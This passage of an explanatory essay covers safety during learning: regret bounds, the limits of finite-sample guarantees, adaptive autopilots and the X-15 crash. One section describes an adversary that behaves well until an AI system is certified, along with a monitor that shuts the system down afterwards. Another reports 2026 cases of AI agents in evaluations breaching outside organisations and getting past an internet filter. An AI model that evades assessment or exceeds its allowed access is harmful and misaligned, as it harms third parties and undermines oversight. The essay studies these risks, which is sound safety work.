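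In the proof, the state grows exponentially before the controller has enough information to stop it. Suppose, as a simplification, that the state doubles at every step and each step reveals the machine's response in only one new direction. With 10 directions to learn, the state grows about a thousandfold before the controller has learned them all. With 30, it grows about a billionfold. A real drone would have crashed long before its state grew that much, and the linear rule would have stopped describing the drone accurately.

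Chen and Hazan also give an efficient algorithm that comes close to this limit. It applies large controls to estimate $A$ and $B$, uses the estimates to compute a controller that keeps the machine stable, and only then tries to reduce cost. For general costs, its regret over $T$ steps is at most

$$2^{O(\mathcal{L}\log\mathcal{L})} + \text{a term of order } T^{2/3}.$$

The first term is start-up regret that doesn't grow with $T$, so the average regret still tends to zero. This finite-sample theorem guarantees sublinear regret but permits enormous harm at the beginning.

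Earlier work avoided the exponential term by giving the learner a stabilising controller, which keeps the state bounded under bounded disturbances. Engineers often have such a controller for ordinary machines. It serves the same purpose as the safe baseline policy in other methods, and Chen and Hazan's lower bound shows how much a learner can lose without one.

### Errors that the failure probability leaves out

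A finite-sample guarantee has the form "if the assumptions hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ the agent is safe". The δ covers sampling error, the chance that an unlucky set of observations misleads the learner, but not the chance that an assumption is false. So the overall probability of harm is at most δ plus the probability that the assumptions fail.

If δ is 1% and an engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that the assumptions are wrong, the combined bound is 6%. Reducing δ to one in a million takes three times as many harmless trials in the simple test above, but lowers the combined bound only to about 5%. Past that point, checking the assumptions would do more good than reducing δ further.

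Repeating the same tests can make the limit on the probability of harm look lower than it is. Suppose a company runs deterministic software 3 million times in a simulator, but the runs are 3,000 repetitions of the same 1,000 scenarios. Repeating a scenario adds no information, so if no run ends in harm, the real limit is about 0.3%, not the one in a million that the formula gives for 3 million independent runs. Even this assumes that the company drew the scenarios at random from the conditions the system will meet in use.

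Nor would any choice of δ have protected the patients in the dosing example from a wrong slope.

### An adversary that waits for the certificate

An adversary has a reason to wait until a test ends before causing harm, so the environment that turns harmful after step $n$ is less contrived than it may look. The October 2026 preprint *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) considers an adversary who can interfere with an AI system both during a safety assessment and afterwards. The adversary leaves the system alone until the evaluator certifies it, then starts to interfere.

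During the assessment, the evaluator sees exactly what an untouched system would produce. No test can tell the two apart, however cleverly it chooses its cases. Suppose that the evaluator certifies untouched systems with probability at least $1-\gamma$, where γ is now the chance of withholding a certificate and not a discount factor, and that certification permits $H$ further trials that nobody inspects. If interference raises the probability of a harmful event per trial from $p$ to $v$, the expected number of extra events is at least

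$$H(v-p)(1-\gamma).$$

With 1,000 uninspected trials, an increase from 1% to 50% and a certification probability of 95%, this is about 466 extra events. The formula doesn't depend on the quality of the test. In one of Singh's settings, where the reference rate is 45%, excluding rates one percentage point higher would take about 22,900 trials on average, compared with the 40 available. Even if the evaluator ran all of them, the adversary would still do the same harm afterwards.

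The certificate's error guarantee, which uses the same kind of sequential evidence as an e-process, limits the chance of certifying a system whose event rate is high *during the assessment*. It doesn't extend to later operation without the further assumption that the system will keep behaving as it did.

Singh tested the effect on simulated tasks for an AI agent that uses software tools. The system earned its certificate in all 48 assessment histories. From each history, Singh then ran four more tasks with interference and four without. The 192 tasks with interference produced 96 security violations, and the 191 completed tasks without it produced none.

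The remedy is to keep watching after certification and to shut the system down when the evidence turns against it. Singh's monitor is a betting test of the claim that the event rate is at most a reference rate $p_0$. It spreads its stake over $H$ possible higher rates and stops the system permanently when the evidence reaches $1/\alpha$, which limits the chance of a false alarm to α. For deployments of at least 8 trials, the number of events beyond $p_0$ per trial is never more than

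$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}H\left(\log\tfrac{H}{\alpha} + \tfrac{1-p_0}{4p_0}\right)} + 1.$$

The bound holds in every run, even against an adversary who can see the monitor's current evidence. With a reference rate of $p_0$ = 0.1, α = 0.05 and 1,000 trials, it permits at most 79 events more than the reference rate allows for. For 100,000 trials the bound is 916, so the permitted excess per trial falls as the deployment gets longer. The bound is much looser for rarer events. With $p_0$ = 0.001 and 1,000 trials, it permits 361 excess events when the reference rate allows for only one event.

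Spreading the stake over different rates matters because an adversary can exploit a monitor that bets on a single rate above the limit, such as the warehouse alarm tuned to a 5% collision rate. The adversary can keep the actual rate above the limit but too low for the evidence to grow, and the excess then rises in proportion to the length of the deployment.

Singh also ran the monitor in 48 matched simulated deployments of 24 tasks each, against an adversary that knew the monitor's rule and could see its evidence.

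| Monitor | Violations per deployment |
|---|---|
| None | 12.00 |
| Bets on one higher rate | 4.71 |
| Spreads its stake over many rates | 3.81 |

The monitor with the spread stake stopped 45 of the 48 deployments, and neither monitor raised an alarm in the 48 runs without interference. Much of the drop in violations came from running fewer tasks, an average of 12.21 instead of 24.00. At the unmonitored rate of one violation for every two tasks, the tasks not run would account for about 5.9 of the 8.2 violations avoided. The violation rate among the tasks that did run also fell, from 50% to about 31%.

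These are simulated tasks in a single-author preprint, and Singh hasn't released the code or the detailed records. The mathematical guarantee holds only if the adversary can't alter the outcome records or reverse a shutdown.

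## When does the learning period matter in practice?

Safety guarantees that hold from the first step require data and prior knowledge and reduce reward, so a designer may reasonably ask how much harm the learning period does in practice. Aircraft engineers faced this question decades before reinforcement learning researchers did. In the 1950s they began building autopilots that adjust themselves in flight, because an aircraft responds to its controls very differently in thin air than near the ground. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the field that grew out of this work.

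### How an adaptive controller tunes itself

The MIT rule, an early method from 1958, compares the aircraft's response to the pilot's commands with that of a reference model, a formula for how the aircraft should respond. The rule keeps adjusting the controller's settings in whichever direction reduces the difference. Engineers soon found that this could make an aircraft unstable if the adjustment lagged behind the measurement, so they began to derive adjustment rules from stability proofs.

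Suppose the rate at which an aircraft's nose pitches, $x$, follows the equation

$$\dot x = ax + u,$$

where $\dot x$ is the rate of change of $x$, $u$ is the control and $a$ is a number that the controller doesn't know. If $a$ is above zero, any disturbance grows by itself. The controller applies $u = r - Kx$, where $r$ is the pilot's command and the gain, $K$, is the strength of the correction. The reference model is $\dot x_m = -3x_m + r$. If $a = 1$, a gain of 4 makes the aircraft match the model exactly, but the controller starts with a gain of 0. Writing $e = x - x_m$ for the error and γ for the learning rate, it adjusts the gain by the rule $\dot K = \gamma x e$.

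The stability proof combines the error in the response and the error in the gain into one quantity:

$$V = \frac{e^2}{2} + \frac{(K-4)^2}{2\gamma}.$$

The rate of change of $V$ is exactly $-3e^2$. So $V$ falls whenever there is an error, and since it can't fall below zero, the error tends to zero as long as the commands stay bounded. This is a long-run result, and Annaswamy and Fradkov describe the field's aim between 1965 and 1985 in similar terms, as a well-behaved system that meets its goals asymptotically. The gain may still never reach 4. For example, the controller learns nothing if the pilot gives no commands and the nose stays still.

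### What a small lag and some noise can do

The proof assumes that the equation describes the aircraft exactly, but real control surfaces take time to move and real sensors are noisy. In *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982) analyzed and simulated a wide class of adaptive algorithms under such conditions. They found that these departures from the equation could make the algorithms unstable.

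For example, according to the simple aircraft's equation, every gain above 1 is stable, however large. But if commands pass through two lags of a tenth of a second each before the control surface moves, the gain has to stay below 16.2. Above that, the corrections arrive so late that each swing is larger than the one before.

The adjustment rule does not keep the gain below 16.2. When the pilot gives no command, the reference response is zero, so the error is just the measured value of $x$ and the rule becomes $\dot K = \gamma x^2$. This is never negative, so the gain can only go up. With γ = 1, rapid sensor noise of about 0.1 raises the gain by 0.01 per second, taking it from 4 to 16.2 in about 20 minutes. The controller then fails, despite the theorem's guarantee of good long-run behaviour. Because the aircraft flies well until that point, the failure is hard to catch in a short test.

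In a fuller report, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) traced the problem to two parts of the system with infinite gain, meaning that the size of the output isn't limited to any fixed multiple of the input's size. In a note to the 1985 journal version, an editor wrote that the paper had already caused years of discussion among specialists.

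### The loss of an X-15

By then, a self-tuning controller had played a part in the fatal crash of an X-15, a rocket plane that flew above the atmosphere and at more than six times the speed of sound. One of the three X-15s had an adaptive controller, the MH-96. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the controller raised its gain until the controls oscillated slightly, on the verge of instability, and lowered it when the oscillation exceeded a set size. The MH-96 flew 65 times from December 1961. Pilots thought it clearly better than the fixed controllers in the other two aircraft for flight outside the atmosphere and for re-entry.

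The last of those flights was on 15 November 1967. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct it in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, the motor of an experiment in the wingtip began to arc at high altitude and disturbed the aircraft's electronics. Warning lights came on, but the mission continued. The aircraft drifted sideways and, almost four minutes after launch, went into a spin. Half a minute later it came out of the spin in an upside-down dive. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth to their limits at full speed. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds later, and the pilot, Michael Adams, died.

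The gain was high because the controls have almost no effect in thin air. As the aircraft fell into denser air, the gain should have dropped, but it rose instead. NASA's 1971 report explains that large, slow signals could saturate the electronics and mask the fast oscillation that the gain changer was measuring.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft. They also list many other causes. Nobody had tested the experiment's motor for high altitude, one of the pilot's instruments had two easily confused modes, and he apparently forgot to switch off the MH-96 when he took over manually. Ground control could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it when the first faults appeared. NASA (2015) adds that people had considered the oscillation harmless on its own.

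Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008) take a more optimistic view in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*. They simulated the aircraft with one control surface having lost 80% of its effectiveness, and the simulated MH-96 lost control in much the same way. A modern adaptive controller with a stability proof recovered from the same fault. They conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely with such a controller.

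The evidence doesn't fully support this claim. They assumed the size and type of the fault, their simulated aircraft never came out of its spin, although the real one did, and they note that the model probably loses accuracy early in the dive. A better controller also wouldn't have corrected the pilot's instruments. Still, the simulation makes it plausible that the MH-96 was a weak link.

The MH-96 came before the stability proofs of the 1970s and had no long-run guarantee, so the crash doesn't contradict any long-run theorem. Even if one had applied, a theorem about the limit would have been little use in those 17 seconds. The controller had been in use for almost six years, so the crash didn't happen in an initial learning period. But an adaptive controller has to retune whenever conditions change, so a dangerous period can come back at any time.

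The earlier record was also weaker evidence of safety than it may have seemed. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call this the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Yet the 64 earlier flights without a loss showed only that the risk of loss was below 4.6% per flight, at 95% confidence by the exact binomial bound.

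### Limits on the first seconds

For the simple aircraft, the stability proof also gives finite-time bounds. $V$ starts at 8/γ and never rises, so the error cannot exceed $4/\sqrt{\gamma}$, and it can be above 0.1 for at most 267/γ seconds in total. Raising γ from 1 to 100 lowers the error limit from 4 to 0.4 and the time limit from 267 seconds to 2.7 seconds.

Faster learning improves the guarantee under the ideal equation, but it makes the real aircraft less safe because the controller also responds faster to noise. With γ = 100, the gain drifts from 4 to 16.2 in 12 seconds instead of 20 minutes.

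The limit of 267/γ seconds is a total, like the cap on mistakes in a Uniform-PAC guarantee, so the errors may still come late. A bound on the settling time, after which the error stays small, needs another assumption. Engineers usually require "persistent excitation", which means that the commands keep varying enough to reveal the unknown settings. In the ideal model, the error in the settings then shrinks exponentially. At a rate of 0.3 per second, it falls to a hundredth of its size in about 15 seconds, ignoring a constant factor. But moving an aircraft about to learn how it flies can be dangerous. In 1960 Feldbaum named this tension "dual control", because a controller has to probe the system and be cautious with it at the same time.

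Another response is to cap the gain. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) note in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that most earlier replies to Rohrs were qualitative, or held only near the desired behaviour. Their method, for machines with a single state variable, limits the gain to a fixed maximum. To set this maximum, the designer must know a range for $a$ and something about the lag. If $a$ lies between −1 and 1, the maximum for the simple aircraft must be above 4, so that the controller can always match the model, and below 16.2, so that the lag can't destabilise the aircraft.

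Hussain and colleagues prove that the error then stays within an explicit limit for any bounded command, and that the method can handle Rohrs's example. But the limit can be very loose. With γ = 1 and commands that keep the reference response between −1 and 1, it exceeds 150. Chen and Hazan's exponential lower bound shows that for some unknown unstable machines, no controller can do well at first.

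*Adaptive Differential Thrust Methodology for Lateral/Directional Stability of an Aircraft* (2015) describes a simulated aircraft that has lost its vertical tail and steers with its engines. When the model was up to 30% wrong, the errors took about 15 seconds to settle to zero. That delay may be fine at cruising altitude, but the X-15 broke up only 17 seconds after it began to oscillate.

Flight tests of a controller that learns in the air show how engineers make the learning period tolerable. In one test in *$\mathcal{L}_1$ Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021), the pilot of a remote-controlled aircraft took off in a stable configuration, climbed to a test altitude and only then switched on feedback that made the aircraft harder to control. The learning controller made large roll errors at first but quickly learned the new dynamics. The pilot then returned to the stable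 configuration and landed. The errors were acceptable because nobody was on board, the aircraft had room to recover, and the pilot could return to a safe configuration.

Researchers who apply these methods to reinforcement learning now require safety throughout the learning process, not only in the limit. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, call a system safe only if it never enters an unsafe state from the start onward. They observe that most real-world applications need safety during training.

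### AI agents that reached outside systems in 2026

Software agents can also affect the outside world before their developers finish training or testing them. From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (OpenAI, 2026, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*). On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

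At the end of the same month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). According to OpenAI, an agent in one of its training runs got past a filter on its internet access in September and queried an outside chatbot (Press Trust of India, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*).

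In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI writes that after the July attack it paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic writes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After the September incident, OpenAI stopped the affected run and announced a broader pause for its most capable models.

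No eventual-safety theorem covered any of these systems, so the incidents neither confirm nor refute one. They show only that training and testing can affect the outside world, as they did here, although theorists often assume that an agent affects nobody else until it has finished learning.

### Where early mistakes matter less

Many early mistakes do little harm. Paul Christiano's *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. For example, if a warehouse robot puts every parcel on the wrong shelf for a day, somebody can put them back and retrain the robot overnight. Christiano proposes studying this setting separately because it removes rare disasters and leaves the problem of what to train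 the system to do.

A simulator goes further, because the designer can reset it after every crash. Most reinforcement learning works this way, and a theorem that allows a million crashes in a simulator may be satisfactory. Including real hardware helps. When engineers connected the actual MH-96 electronics to a full-size ground simulator of the X-15, the pilot's controls shook and the stick wandered, even though computer studies and test flights in another aircraft had come first. But Jeb Orr, who worked on the later accident analysis, told NASA that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed the fatal oscillation, which an older pencil-and-paper method predicts. A simulator also doesn't protect anyone if the agent can get out of it, as the agents in the July evaluation did.

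A learner may also be too weak at first to do much harm. Whether this helps depends on whether its abilities or its safety grows faster. Suppose the harm an agent could do doubles every two months, while its chance of doing it halves every month. After a year, the expected harm is 1/64 of what it was. If the harm instead doubles every month and the chance halves every two months, the expected harm is 64 times as large. A guarantee of eventual safety can hold in either case. The argument from early weakness also applies better to an agent that starts from nothing than to one whose extensive earlier training has taught it to write software before reinforcement learning begins.

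### Can people undo most of what an agent does?

Whether the learning period matters in practice depends on how much of the early damage people can repair. Researchers disagree about this even when the damage comes from ordinary actions rather than freak events such as cosmic rays flipping bits.

One proposal is to assume that a learner following some baseline policy, such as a human advisor's, could always get back to the best course quickly. A learner that stays close to the baseline then can't lose much, and researchers can prove performance bounds without assuming a small, fully observable world. Critics object that in the real world getting back is usually impossible, for example after a company publishes a document or a patient has an operation.

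The reply is that an exact return isn't necessary, because most actions that look reasonable have no very important irreversible consequences. The assumption would then be approximately true, and the guarantee would be as good as the approximation.

The two sides partly mean different things by "reversible". Almost no action is reversible in the strict sense, but a robot that scratches a shelf has lost very little. A safety guarantee should concern the value that nobody can recover, so the reply has the better definition. Its weakness is that it covers only "most" actions, and rare exceptions add up. If one reasonable-looking action in 100,000 does serious permanent damage, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day has a 63% chance of doing such damage within 100 days. The reply also covers only actions that look reasonable. A human advisor mostly takes such actions, but an agent that explores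 by itself may not, and the asymptotically optimal agents must eventually try every computable plan.

### When an eventual guarantee is enough

An eventual guarantee puts no limit on the time $T$ after which the agent is safe, so any limit on early harm has to come from somewhere else. Suppose that one step can do at most $c$ units of harm that nobody can repair. The operators stop the agent once the harm reaches a budget $B$, but they need time to notice, and the agent takes $m$ more steps before it stops. Just before the harm reaches the budget, the total is below $B$. The next step adds at most $c$, and the $m$ steps after it add at most $mc$. So

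$$\text{total harm} < B + (m+1)\,c.$$

$T$ doesn't appear in this bound. If $c$ and $m$ are small and known, the operators can accept not knowing when the agent will become safe, because they know the most they can lose while finding out. The eventual guarantee then gives them reason to expect the learning to succeed if they can afford to continue. A robot that makes one trip a minute and damages at most \$20 of goods per trip can cost at most \$2,220 with a budget of \$1,000 and an hour's delay.

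Three further requirements are easy to overlook. The operators must be able to see the harm, or the total they track will be wrong. The harm must not trap the agent, because an agent in a trap counts as successful under many long-run theorems. Conditions must also stay stable, since each change may start a new learning period with a new budget.

| Case | Worst permanent harm in one step | Can people stop it in time? | Is an eventual guarantee enough? |
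|---|---|---|---|
| Learner in a simulator | None, if it can't get out | There is nothing to stop | Yes, for the training |
| Robot that shelves parcels | A broken parcel | Yes, within the hour | Yes |
| Remote-controlled test aircraft | Loss of the aircraft | Usually, by going back to the stable configuration | Only if the owner can afford the loss |
| Agent that is weak at first | Grows with its abilities | Perhaps not later on | Only if it becomes safe before it becomes dangerous |
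| X-15 | Death of the pilot | No, with 17 seconds from oscillation to break-up | No |
| OpenAI's agents in July 2026 | A breach of another organisation's systems | No, since OpenAI identified them a week after the attack | No |

The warehouse robot that learns about shortcuts by hitting people fails the first condition. Even one death exceeds any acceptable limit on harm, so stopping the robot promptly afterwards doesn't help.

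Even in the simulator, the designer eventually has to decide when to stop training and release the policy. No number of clean runs can show that $T$ has passed, so that decision needs a finite-sample test.
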